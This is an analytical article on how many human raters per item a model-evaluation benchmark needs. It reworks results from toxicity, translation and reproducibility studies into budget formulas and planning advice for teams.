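Extra raters help most when the budget is small, as The Decoder notes in its caption to the blog post's graph. With a large budget, the p-value is close to zero at almost any K, so more raters per comment can add little. With 10,000 ratings on D3code, even five per comment would separate these two models on TV with a p-value far below 0.001.

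### How eight comments can be enough

The TV designs in the table have between one and eight items. So few items can work in the simulation because model B has the same kind of fault on every item. On an average Toxicity comment, the noise moves B's chance of answering "toxic" by about 11 percentage points. Two panels of 120 people from the same population typically differ by only four or five points, so B's fault is visible on most individual comments. Eight comments are therefore more than enough, particularly since the study's test leaves out most of the random variation in which items are in the benchmark.

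Real models often fail on particular topics. Suppose toxicity filter B does worse than filter A only on comments about religion, which make up one comment in 20. A random set of eight comments contains none about religion 66 per cent of the time. The filters are then equally good on the whole benchmark, and the p-value averages about 0.5. Even if one comment about religion were always enough to show that B is worse, the average p-value over many such benchmarks would be about 0.33, far above 0.05.

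More raters can't fix this. If A's whole lead comes from a share s of the items, and the lead is the same size on each of them, then with N random items the average lead is at most

√(s·N / (1 − s))

standard deviations, however many people rate each item. With s = 0.05 and N = 8, that is 0.65. The study's threshold requires about 2.3, which takes at least 103 items. If only one comment in 100 is affected, it takes at least 536.

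A budget of 1,000 ratings allows fewer than ten ratings per item for 103 items, and fewer than two for 536. A team that worries about narrow failures may therefore have to use fewer than ten raters per item, even when it wants to measure the spread of opinion. It could also deliberately look for comments about religion and report them separately, but each topic treated this way needs its own budget.

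A p-value from eight comments is therefore evidence about a fault that affects every comment. Some real faults do. A filter might be slightly too lenient on all comments, and many ratings on a small set would reveal that cheaply. But a team comparing two unfamiliar models usually doesn't know in advance whether a fault will affect every comment or only some.

### The gap between the models

The budget depends at least as much on how different the two models are. This is easiest to see for accuracy with two possible answers and one rating per item. A's advantage on a comment is then (p − q)·(2p − 1), where p and q are the chances that a person and model B call it toxic. The noise pulls q towards "toxic" as often as towards "not toxic", so on average p − q = (ε/2)·(2p − 1), and

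A's expected lead = (ε/2) · average of (2p − 1)².

Halving ε halves the lead. The random error in the lead hardly changes, so the benchmark needs about four times as many items to show it. For the Toxicity data, the formula gives these figures:

| Noise level ε | A's lead in accuracy | Single ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.054 | 760 |
| 0.3 | 0.041 | 1,300 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 11,000 |
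| 0.05 | 0.007 | 44,000 |

The headline figure of 1,000 ratings applies to the upper part of this table. Showing a lead of one percentage point, enough to change the rankings on many leaderboards, would take about 20,000 single ratings. It would take fewer to compare two real filters that each give one fixed answer per comment and mostly agree. If they disagreed on 10 per cent of comments, about 5,400 ratings would show a one-point lead.

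With TV, the best K should also rise as the gap between the models shrinks, so no single K can be right for every pair of models. A shift in B's answers is visible on an item only if it is larger than the chance difference between two panels, and that difference shrinks slowly as ratings are added. When the models are closer, much of the extra money should therefore go on more ratings for each item.

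The team's follow-up, which resampled real ratings, provides a check on the effect of ε because it lists budgets for noise levels of 0.3 and 0.2. For the version that ignores who gave which rating, as the original study does, Pandita and colleagues report the smallest sufficient budgets for eight metrics on three datasets. Reducing ε from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the budget in 19 of the 24 cases, and in 16 of those by a factor of 2 or 2.5. The formula predicts a factor of about 2.25, which is good agreement given that the budgets come in such large steps.

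The follow-up's budgets for Toxicity look better than the original's, with accuracy at ε = 0.3 needing only 500 ratings instead of 2,500. This is probably an artefact of having five real ratings per comment. If all five people called a comment toxic, resampling their ratings can never produce a "not toxic", so the comment counts as one on which everybody agrees. That raises the average of (2p − 1)² from 0.27 to about 0.42 and the predicted lead from 0.04 to 0.062, close to the 0.061 that the follow-up reports.

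### Why the companion paper asks for 25,000

In their paper on numerical scores, Homan and colleagues conclude that current practice is inadequate because test sets rarely have 25,000 to 50,000 ratings. That is 25 to 50 times the budget of 1,000 ratings in the Google Research study, which the same four people wrote.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the gap between the models. The table shows the companion paper's smallest sufficient budgets for mean absolute error, the metric based on average scores.

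| Dataset | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 40,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| MHS (hate speech) | 20,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| MultiDomain (offensive tweets) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech in tweets) | not reached | 100,000 | 10,000 |

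ε means different things in the two papers, so it is fairer to compare the typical shift each value produces, relative to how much people disagree about the same comment. On Toxicity, ε = 0.1 in the companion paper moves a comment's average score by about a quarter of the standard deviation of its individual ratings. In *Forest vs Tree*, ε = 0.3 moves the share of "toxic" answers by 0.11, which is also about a quarter of the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no rating (about 0.43).

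So these two settings describe roughly the same gap, and they require similar budgets. The budget is 2,000 ratings in the companion paper, with 100 on each of 20 comments, and 1,000 for TV in *Forest vs Tree*, with 120 on each of eight. The different metrics and the coarse steps between budgets could easily explain the factor of two, so the papers don't really contradict each other on the one dataset they share.

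The higher figures come from smaller gaps and from other datasets. HS-Brexit is an extreme case, requiring 100,000 ratings at ε = 0.1. Most of its tweets are probably so close to the bottom of the scale that lowering model B's scores further changes almost nothing. Model A's lead there is only 0.004, compared with 0.021 on Toxicity.

Homan and colleagues' minimum of 25 raters for each of 1,000 items also comes to 25,000 ratings, but it is the minimum for a fixed number of items, not the smallest total across all designs. They don't specify in their conclusion which dataset or noise level it applies to. For Toxicity at ε = 0.1, their table includes a design that needs less than a tenth as many ratings, though it has only 20 comments and so has all the weaknesses of a small benchmark.

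Someone planning a benchmark can't know the right ε in advance, because the benchmark is meant to measure the gap between the models. But they can decide how large a difference would matter. Depending on that size, 1,000 ratings may be enough or far too few.

### Uneven answers and longer lists of options

Pandita and colleagues also varied the number of possible answers and how strongly one answer dominates. In the made-up distributions where one answer dominates, no metric needed more than 1,000 ratings at ε = 0.3. Accuracy needed 1,000 however many answers were possible. TV needed 500 with two to five answers and 250 with twelve. KL-divergence needed 1,000 with two answers and 500 with more. Wins needed 500 with twelve answers and 1,000 otherwise.

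The type of noise largely explains why a question with twelve possible answers needs no more ratings than one with two. On each item, most of the noise goes to one or two randomly chosen answers. With twelve possible answers, the one that gets the most noise receives nearly two thirds of it on average. An answer that 7 per cent of people would give then rises to about 24 per cent in model B's output, which is a conspicuous mistake. A model that spread its errors evenly would raise the same answer only from 7.0 to 7.4 per cent, and would probably be much harder to tell from model A. The study didn't test evenly spread noise, so its results don't show that questions with many possible answers need few ratings in general.

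There is no matching list of budgets for the balanced distributions. The paper says only how the p-values move. For TV, they fall steadily as K rises when there are many possible answers. For accuracy with two possible answers, the published settings are enough to work out the cost:

| Simulated data | Average share of the leading answer | Average of (2p − 1)² | Ratings needed, one per item | Ratings needed, five per item |
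|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made up, unbalanced | 77% | 0.34 | 780 | 980 |
| Toxicity | 51% | 0.27 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| D3code | 68% | 0.22 | 2,200 | 2,300 |
| Made up, balanced | 50% | 0.14 | 5,300 | 4,300 |

With one rating per item, the balanced version needs almost seven times as many ratings as the unbalanced one. If the results table had included it, the 1,000-rating figure would have looked less general for accuracy. The number of ratings needed depends on how far each item is from an even split, which (2p − 1)² measures, and not on the overall balance of answers. Toxicity is split almost evenly overall but needs fewer ratings than D3code, because more of its individual comments are clear-cut.

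In the last row, five ratings per item work better than one, even though the metric is accuracy. Raters are closely divided on most of these items, so matching a single rater is weak evidence that a model is better. Voting increases A's lead by a factor of 2.26, from 0.021 to 0.048, while having a fifth as many items increases the random error by a factor of at most √5, or 2.24. Dorner and Hardt proved that voting can't increase the lead by as much as √K when only the raters vote, but here both models vote as well. The gain is modest, and it might disappear for models that give one fixed answer.

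Korn and Welty illustrate these tests with a mailbox in which 99 per cent of emails are spam and 1 per cent are important. The published simulations differ greatly from this example. In the most uneven one, answers split 77 to 23 on average, and the items resemble one another: most people prefer the less common answer on only about 2 per cent of them. In the mailbox, people would presumably agree about nearly every email, and the difficulty is that important ones are rare.

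With 1,000 emails and one rating each, a benchmark would contain about ten important emails. With eight emails and 120 ratings each, it would contain no important emails 92 per cent of the time. A filter that marks everything as spam would be 99 per cent accurate on average, so accuracy would be a poor metric however many ratings each email gets. With this kind of imbalance, the number of emails matters more than the number of ratings per email, and the number of important emails the team finds matters most.

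## When the same people rate many items

*Forest vs Tree* assumes every rating comes from a different person, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. Someone who objects to swearing will object to it in every item, so a second rating from that person adds less information than a rating from someone else.

### Five people and 1,000 ratings

Suppose half of all raters are strict and call 70 per cent of comments toxic, while the other half are lenient and call 30 per cent toxic. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all comments are equally toxic. Five people each judge the same 200 comments, giving 1,000 ratings. If each rating had come from a different person, the share of "toxic" answers would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. With five people it is about nine points, because a panel can easily have four strict members or only one. As an estimate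 of how toxic the population finds the comments, the 1,000 ratings are about as precise as 30 ratings from 30 different people.

Leniency matters less when a benchmark compares two models, because both are scored against the same raters. It still matters if one model is stricter than the other. Suppose filter A flags 40 of the 200 comments as toxic that filter B allows, and the filters agree on the rest. On average, strict raters agree with A on 28 of the 40 and lenient raters agree with B on 28, so neither filter is better across the whole population. But a panel of five can't be split evenly between strict and lenient raters, so every panel favours one filter. A test that treats the ratings as independent would find a significant difference nearly half the time, when it should do so 5 per cent of the time.

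A larger benchmark makes this worse. With 2,000 such comments and the same five people, the test would find a significant difference more than 95 per cent of the time, because the extra comments measure that panel's taste more precisely.

### Resampling real raters

To account for such habits, Pandita and colleagues built the simulated benchmarks in their May 2026 follow-up from real ratings instead of Dirichlet distributions. They drew items and raters with replacement from an existing dataset and looked up the answers those people had given. They drew the raters in three ways.

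The crossed scheme draws N items and K raters, and every drawn rater judges every drawn item, so a strict rater is strict across all of them. This requires a dataset in which everyone rated everything, so the researchers used it only for DICES. The batch scheme follows how the Toxicity ratings were collected. It draws batches of 20 comments, then comments within each batch, then K raters for the batch from the people who rated it. The item-by-item scheme draws K raters for each item from that item's raters. A strict rater may be drawn for one item but not the next, so this scheme, like the original study, doesn't account for rater habits.

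The models' answers come from the same people. Model A's answers are from a second draw of raters on the same items, and model B's are from another draw, with a share ε of the answers changed at random. The budgets, noise levels and number of repetitions match the original study, but the largest K is 100 instead of 500.

Four of the eight metrics use the plurality vote: accuracy, precision (how often the raters' vote matches when the model gives a particular label), recall (how often the model matches when the raters' vote gives that label) and F1, which combines precision and recall. The other four compare answer shares: Wins, KL-divergence, mean absolute error (MAE, which in this paper is TV on a different scale) and Jensen-Shannon distance (which is based on KL-divergence but stays finite when an answer is missing).

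The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance at ε = 0.3, with the best K in brackets.

| Metric | DICES, item by item | DICES, crossed | Toxicity, item by item | Toxicity, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Precision | 50,000 (1) | not reached | 1,000 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Recall | 2,500 (40) | 2,500 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
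| F1 | 2,500 (40) | 2,500 (40) | 500 (1) | 1,000 (1) |
| MAE | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Wins | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (4) | 2,500 (4) |
| KL-divergence | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (100) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (40) |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (10) | 1,000 (10) |

On DICES, tracking raters at this noise level raises the required budget only for precision, which then needs more than the study's maximum of 50,000 ratings. Accuracy still needs 5,000 ratings, although its p-value rises from 0.019 to 0.045. The best K for MAE rises from 40 to 100. These other changes are small partly because the best designs already have at least 40 raters, so one strict person has little effect.

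On Toxicity, the budget for accuracy rises fivefold, from 500 ratings to 2,500, and the best K stays at 1. The coarse steps between budgets exaggerate the increase. The p-values at those budgets are 0.035 and 0.009, so by a rough calculation about 400 and 1,200 ratings would have been enough, which is a threefold increase.

The strictness and leniency of raters probably explain only part of the difference between the last two columns, because some of it comes from the resampling. Drawing 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20 gives only about 13 different comments, and with one rater per batch, every repeated comment has the same gold rating. These copies alone could multiply the number of ratings needed by 1.3 to 1.9. The item-by-item scheme draws from more than 100,000 comments and hardly ever repeats one.

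The accuracy figures for DICES also conflict with the recall figures. According to the paper, each label's recall is weighted by the number of items with that label, which makes overall recall mathematically the same as accuracy. The two give the same lead on Toxicity, but they need different budgets on DICES, and on D3code the best K is 100 for accuracy and 1 for recall. Perhaps the program weighted every label equally, which would make little difference on Toxicity because its two labels are about equally common. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

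Tracking raters matters much more on DICES when the gap between the models is smaller. At ε = 0.2, accuracy reaches significance with 25,000 ratings under the item-by-item scheme, but doesn't reach it under the crossed scheme even with 50,000. F1 needs 5,000 ratings under the item-by-item scheme and 50,000 under the crossed scheme. Every metric that reaches significance under the crossed scheme does best at K = 100, the highest value in the study, so the real optimum may be higher.

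Pandita and colleagues ran only the item-by-item scheme on D3code, although each D3code rater labelled 40 items. The evidence on rater habits therefore comes from two other datasets.

### More people or more ratings per item

DICES and Toxicity seem to give opposite advice about K, but a change to the earlier variance formula can reconcile them. Split the variance between ratings of the same item into two parts. V_raters is the part that comes from stable differences between people, in this case how much model A's lead depends on who is rating, and V_rest is everything else. If the same K people judge all N items, then

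variance of the lead = V_items / N + V_raters / K + V_rest / (N·K).

Adding items does not shrink the middle term. In the crossed scheme at K = 100, the term is the same with 500 conversations as with 100. This is probably why accuracy could fail to reach significance at any budget.

For a fixed budget B = N·K, the variance is lowest at

K = √(B · V_raters / V_items).

If items vary 25 times as much as raters, the best K is 10 for a budget of 2,500 ratings and 20 for a budget of 10,000. So when a single panel judges every item, a high K can help even if the score is a plain average. Without rater habits, the best K for such a score was 1.

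Batches remove that advantage. With batches of 20 items, a budget of B ratings always involves B/20 groups of ratings by one person, whatever K is. A budget of 2,500 gives 125 of them, either as 125 batches with one rater each or as 25 batches with five. The formula becomes

variance of the lead = (K · V_items + 20 · V_raters + V_rest) / B,

and the best K is 1 again, as it was for accuracy on Toxicity. Smaller batches reduce the variance, because they spread the same ratings over more people.

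In the crossed scheme, K is both the number of ratings per conversation and the number of people in the whole benchmark, so the scheme can't separate the effects of the two. Pandita and colleagues conclude that dataset creators should "seriously consider increasing the number of annotators who respond to each input". Their DICES results for MAE support that. But for accuracy, part of the benefit they attribute to a higher K would also come from hiring more people and giving each of them fewer items.

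The crossed scheme probably overstates the harm as well, because its simulated models have the habits of individual raters. Model A's answers come from the same panel of K people for every conversation, and the simulation draws a new panel in each run. If A's panel is unusually strict and B's is not, B can match the gold ratings better despite its added noise. A real filter may also be strict, but it is equally strict in every test, so when a team compares two particular filters, the only chance variation comes from which raters the team gets.

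### Five opinions drawn 100 times

When the simulation gives a Toxicity comment 100 ratings, it repeats the answers of the comment's five real raters about 20 times each, adding no new opinions. If three of the five said "toxic", about 60 per cent of the 100 ratings will be "toxic". But exactly three of five raters would also say "toxic" 23 per cent of the time if 40 per cent of the population found the comment toxic, and 20 per cent of the time if 80 per cent did. Collecting 95 more real ratings would distinguish these cases, but resampling treats the five raters as the entire population.

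To test the effect of having so few raters in the real data, Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, kept all the conversations and ran the simulations again. The p-values then behaved much like those for Toxicity, and the researchers suggest this is because both datasets had few raters. It is therefore hard to conclude anything about toxic comments from the low values of K in the Toxicity columns.

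Even the full DICES data include only 123 raters, so a hundred draws with replacement contain about 69 different people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling a small pool is a poor substitute for a very large annotation project, but they had little choice because few public datasets identify their raters and have enough ratings from each.

### One rating per translation

In a toxicity benchmark, people label the comments once and every model is tested against those labels. But in a translation benchmark people rate each model's output, so a harsh rater can lower one system's score without rating the others. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google, 2024) studies how to organise such ratings so that a repeated evaluation gives the same ranking.

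They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, covering 15 sets of English–German and 13 sets of English–Chinese translations of the same 181 documents. Human translators produced one set in each language. Three people rated each translation using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark every error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

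The translators differed in harshness, and an error that one considered minor could be major to another. They also ranked the English–Chinese systems differently. On a single document, the average correlation between two translators' rankings was only 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. Over all the documents they had both rated, it was 0.85, because most of the disagreement averaged out.

To compare methods, Riley and colleagues simulated many small evaluations by drawing subsets of these ratings. They calculated the stable ranking probability by comparing pairs of simulated evaluations that used the same method. A pair counts as stable only if every significant difference between two systems in one evaluation has the same direction in the other. The 15 German systems give 105 pairs of systems to compare, and a single reversal of a significant difference makes the two evaluations count as unstable.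 The researchers chose this strict measure because some systems were so much worse than others that almost any evaluation would rank them correctly. The difficulty was mostly in ranking systems with similar scores, such as five of the German systems, whose averages were within 0.13 points of one another.

Riley and colleagues then compared one rating per translation with two, keeping the total number of ratings the same, so the evaluations with two ratings covered half as many documents. Results were consistently more stable with one rating, and they recommend it for any fixed budget. This fits the variance formula, because MQM rankings use average scores and rating a translation a second time adds no more raters than rating a new document.

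For English–German, giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without restriction. If that rater is harsh, every system loses points, so their order can stay the same. Just giving each rater the same number of translations from each system helped less, because a rater may be harsh only about certain documents.

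Having the same rater score competing systems doesn't remove every difference between raters, since a harsh rater may also spread the scores further apart and so have more influence on the averages. Riley and colleagues therefore suggest putting each rater's scores on a common scale by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This helped most when different people had rated the competing systems. They also recommend giving raters equal workloads, although in their data this improved stability for English–German but reduced it for English–Chinese.

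The advice to collect one rating contradicts *Forest vs Tree* less than it seems to. Riley and colleagues had three ratings per translation and compared only one rating with two, so they didn't test ten or 100. Their raters were experienced professionals, and they warn that the result may not carry over to non-experts. They also ranked systems by average quality, where differences of opinion are unwanted noise. A metric such as TV is meant to capture those differences, and the translation study doesn't address how many raters that requires.

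### What translation evaluations do now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a large annual comparison of translation systems, collected exactly two ratings per passage, rather than one, for most languages in 2025 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For each rating, an annotator marked errors and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. The organisers wanted to measure agreement between annotators and to have good data for testing automatic metrics, which are different goals from ranking systems as cheaply as possible. Every annotator for a language also completed the same control task, so that the organisers could estimate each person's bias.

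Two annotators supplied all 7,562 ratings for English–Ukrainian, while 40 supplied the 7,182 for English–Japanese. Both evaluations have K = 2, but a third annotator with different standards could have changed the Ukrainian results far more than a 41st could have changed the Japanese ones. A significance test that treats passages as the only source of random variation can't show this difference.

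Newer methods go further in sharing raters between systems. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score several translations of the same document together on one screen. Showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, so the same money would buy about 45 per cent more ratings. The average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. Rankings from part of the data matched the full ranking only slightly better than with one translation at a time (0.813 against 0.802). A translation also scored slightly but consistently lower when a stronger one appeared beside it.

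Evaluators can also divide a rating budget unequally between systems. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) proposed choosing the next system to rate with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With ten systems, the leader would get about 34 per cent of the ratings and the last about 3 per cent. In simulations on WMT data, this ranked the top systems more reliably than equal shares did. When systems have ratings on different items, the method corrects for item difficulty, but its formula has no term for rater harshness. If a lenient rater scored the leader's extra items, the leader would keep an undeserved advantage.

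WMT (2026) announced plans to use both ideas in that year's comparison, showing translations side by side and adjusting the number of ratings per system as results came in.

A second person can also improve the first person's work instead of rating independently. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators reviewed error annotations made by themselves, a colleague or an automatic system. The original and reviewed ratings aren't independent, so they can't be used to estimate how much people disagree.

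### When other people repeat an evaluation

Simulations can only reuse the raters already in a dataset. A direct test is to repeat a published evaluation with new raters. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight such repeats of six experiments on machine-written text. The teams followed the original procedures as closely as they could.

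| What people judged | Raters in the repeat | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries, first repeat | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Overall quality of summaries, second repeat | 4 | 0 of 1 |
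| Whether paraphrases kept their meaning, first repeat | 120 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept their meaning, second repeat | 120 | 6 of 6 |

The complete ranking stayed the same in five of the eight repeats, and 29 of the 41 pairs of systems kept their order. These counts include pairs whose original difference may have been too small to be significant, so some reversals are unsurprising. Six experiments are too few to estimate a failure rate for human evaluations in general.

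The scientific definitions show how much results can depend on which two people do the rating. In the original experiment, both raters found errors in 16, 33 and 67 per cent of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, two new raters agreed on errors in 57, 51 and 54 per cent. Each system had at least 100 definitions, so if raters were interchangeable, chance would rarely move a percentage by more than about ten points, but the first system's figure rose by 41. More definitions would not have helped, because the two pairs evidently had different ideas of what counts as an error.

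Belz and colleagues had language models repeat the task as a check, and the models' ranking matched the original one. They caution that this does not mean the repeat study was poor, since its two raters may have been unusual. That possibility is a reason not to rely on only two raters.

Among the experiments from 2023 to 2025, those with more raters tended to have more similar scores when repeated. Belz and colleagues measured similarity by a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of a system's scores across the original experiment and its repeats, relative to their average. Values up to about 10 are good, and values above 30 are poor. Of the 14 experiments with seven or more raters, 13 had coefficients below 23. The other, which asked people to count contradicted facts, had a coefficient of 85.

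But these experiments differed in more than the number of raters. One with only three raters had a coefficient of 2.8, among the best. Simple choices between two or three answers also tended to repeat well, and the experiments with many raters often used such tasks. The repeats therefore support using more raters but don't show how many are enough. They are also weak evidence about K, because a study with 120 raters may still collect only a few ratings per item.

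Rankings can also change within one project. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports on two systems that search for documents and write answers from them. Human assessors strongly preferred the first system in one batch of 17 topics and preferred the second in another batch of 25. Between batches, the assessors also switched from comparing whole answers to first listing the facts a good answer should contain. Because both the topics and the method changed, the reversal can't be attributed to the raters alone.

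## Choosing the number of raters for a new benchmark

A team planning a benchmark should first decide what it has to show, because no later decision affects K, the number of ratings per item, as much. A company comparing toxicity filters needs accuracy to learn which one agrees with the majority more often, but it needs TV or another measure of distance to learn which one better predicts how people divide over a comment. In the study, the best K was usually one or two for accuracy and at least 40 for TV. Questions with a factual answer also call for accuracy, and if both models report probabilities, cross-entropy needs only one rating per item.

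### Planning from a pilot

The next step is a pilot with many ratings on a few items, for example 20 ratings on each of 50 comments. Two or three ratings per comment would give a fair idea of how much raters disagree on average, but wouldn't show whether they disagree mildly on most comments or split evenly on a few.

With two possible answers, one figure from the pilot is especially useful. If two randomly chosen raters give the same answer to a comment with probability g, then

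average of (2p − 1)² = 2g − 1,

where p is again the share of people who call a comment toxic. This average determines how large a lead single ratings can show. In the simulated Toxicity data two raters agree 63.5 per cent of the time, so it is 0.27. But a pilot of 50 such comments could easily put it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.35, and the lower figure calls for more than three times as many single ratings as the higher one. It is safer to plan with the lower one.

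In the method Homan and colleagues describe, the team next uses the pilot data to model how people answer, then simulates many benchmarks with different values of N and K. The same steps can be used to check an existing dataset. The simulator estimates both p-values and power (the chance of detecting a real difference), and power is probably the easier target to explain to whoever is paying. The team should also check that the simulated comments vary as much as the real ones, because the measure of fit in *Forest vs Tree* compares only averages.

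Before running any simulations, the team has to choose the smallest difference between two models that it cares about. It should state this difference in the metric's units, such as two percentage points of accuracy, because the noise level ε has no meaning outside the simulator. It can then adjust ε until one model's simulated lead over the other matches that difference.

A benchmark team can then compare different ways of splitting the same budget between items and ratings per item. Using only the study's kind of noise for this comparison would be a mistake, because that noise affects every item and so favours having a few items with many ratings each.

 

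Finally, the team should publish every individual rating with an anonymous rater ID, so that others can apply a different metric or check for strict and lenient raters. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report in *AltRA-Test*, a paper on replacing raters with language models, that many existing datasets leave these IDs out.

### An example with 2,000 ratings

Suppose the pilot data look like the Toxicity data, the models differ by the study's main noise level (ε = 0.3), and the team can pay for 2,000 more ratings. The table shows model A's average lead divided by its standard deviation, roughly calculated from the published settings. The study's threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 2.33.

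| Comments × ratings per comment | Accuracy | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 400 × 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 × 20 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 × 100 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

For accuracy, the team should rate 2,000 comments once each. Five ratings on each of 400 comments just miss the threshold, and 20 ratings on each of 100 comments miss it clearly.

Designs with 20 and 100 ratings per comment work equally well for measuring the spread of opinion, so the team should choose the one with 100 comments and 20 ratings each. It is better at detecting faults that affect few comments. If model B is worse on only one comment in 20, the other model's lead can reach at most about 2.3 standard deviations with 100 comments, and about 1.0 with 20. Single ratings also pass the total variation test, but with one rating per comment, that test is equivalent to the accuracy test.

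The team also has to decide how many people to hire. If each person rates 20 comments, both designs need 100 people. The second design could instead use 20 people who each rate all 100 comments. N and K would stay the same, but the result would depend much more on which people the team hired.

The budget also limits how small a difference the benchmark can detect. With 2,000 single ratings, models that behave like the simulated ones need an accuracy gap of at least about 3.3 percentage points to meet the threshold. Two filters that each give one fixed answer and disagree on 10 per cent of comments need about 1.6 points.

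### When items cost money

The study measures cost by the number of ratings alone, so 2,000 comments rated once cost the same as 20 comments rated 100 times. Leaving out the cost of obtaining the items makes little difference for comments copied from a website, but a large one for tasks that an expert has to write.

Suppose each item costs c and each rating costs r, so that the whole benchmark costs C = N·(c + K·r). For a score that averages over ratings, substituting this into the earlier variance formula gives

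variance = (V_items + V_ratings / K) · (c + K·r) / C.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One is V_items·K·r, which grows with K, and the other is V_ratings·c / K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

K = √((c / r) · (V_ratings / V_items)).

If an item costs $20, a rating costs $1 and the two variances are equal, the best K is √20, or about 4.5. A budget of $10,000 then buys 476 items with one rating each, 400 with five or 250 with 20. Five ratings per item give a variance 29 per cent lower than one rating does, while 20 ratings are no better than one. Anything from three to seven ratings comes within about 3 per cent of the lowest possible variance. The convention of three to five raters can therefore be about right for average scores on fairly expensive items.

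Equal variances are a convenient assumption. For example, if two filters each give one fixed answer and disagree on a random selection of comments, the rating variance under the Toxicity settings is about 2.7 times the item variance, and the best K at the same prices is about seven. If items are free, the formula gives K = 0, which in practice means one rating per item.

The formula doesn't work for TV, because it assumes that K changes only the random error in the lead and not the lead itself. On the evenly split comment described earlier, the gap in TV between models A and B grows from zero with one rating to 0.19 with 100. The design with the lowest variance may therefore have almost no gap to detect. Majority-vote accuracy has the same problem to a lesser degree, since voting also changes the lead.

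For TV, the team has to simulate each split and compare the lead with its standard deviation. At $20 per comment and $1 per rating, $4,000 buys 100 comments with 20 ratings each or 33 comments with 100 ratings each. The two options for K tied in the example above, where comments were free. Here, 100 ratings per comment works better, with a lead of about 4.5 standard deviations compared with 3.5 for 20 ratings, although 33 comments are few for finding narrow faults.

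### What current benchmarks do

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, each model attempted every task three times. Three experts graded each attempt, so each model received nine ratings per task and 1,980 in total.

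The costs are much higher than for toxicity ratings. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, and grading one comparison takes over an hour. On those figures, an item costs up to seven times as much as a rating, so with equal variances the formula gives a K of about 2.6. But seven models were tested on the same tasks, with separate ratings for each, and spreading the cost of a task over all seven lowers the best K to about one.

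The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, so 1,980 comparisons could have covered every task at least once, which would probably have measured the win rate more precisely. With 220 tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error on a win rate near one half is between about two and seven points, depending on how strongly the nine verdicts on a task agree. But repeated grading also allowed OpenAI to report that two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time.

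Smaller evaluations often leave readers unable to make this kind of calculation. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, 23 per cent didn't report how many annotators they used, 15 per cent didn't report how many samples they used, and only 9 per cent reported any statistical metrics. Among the papers that reported a sample count, the median was 170. With that many samples, one of two systems would have to win about 59 per cent of them to meet the threshold in *Forest vs Tree*.

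Benchmarks in general do only slightly better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Thirteen per cent used human ratings in their scoring, and 17 per cent used a language model as a judge. For most benchmark builders, reporting any uncertainty would be a bigger change than moving from five raters to ten.

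### Language models as substitute raters

If a language model could stand in for a human rater, a team could afford as many ratings per item as it liked. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a model can do this, which needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others.

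Suppose two of three raters label a comment toxic, and so does the model. When the test leaves out the dissenter, the model's label matches both remaining raters' labels and the dissenter's matches neither, so the model does better. When the test leaves out one of the other two, the model's label and that rater's each match one of the remaining labels, so they tie. The test repeats this for every item and checks whether the model does significantly better than each rater, after giving the model a small allowance for being cheaper. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the raters.

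Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With some form of prompting, at least one model passed the test on nine of them, but success depended heavily on the question. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed for questions about colour but did poorly on those about shape. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old.

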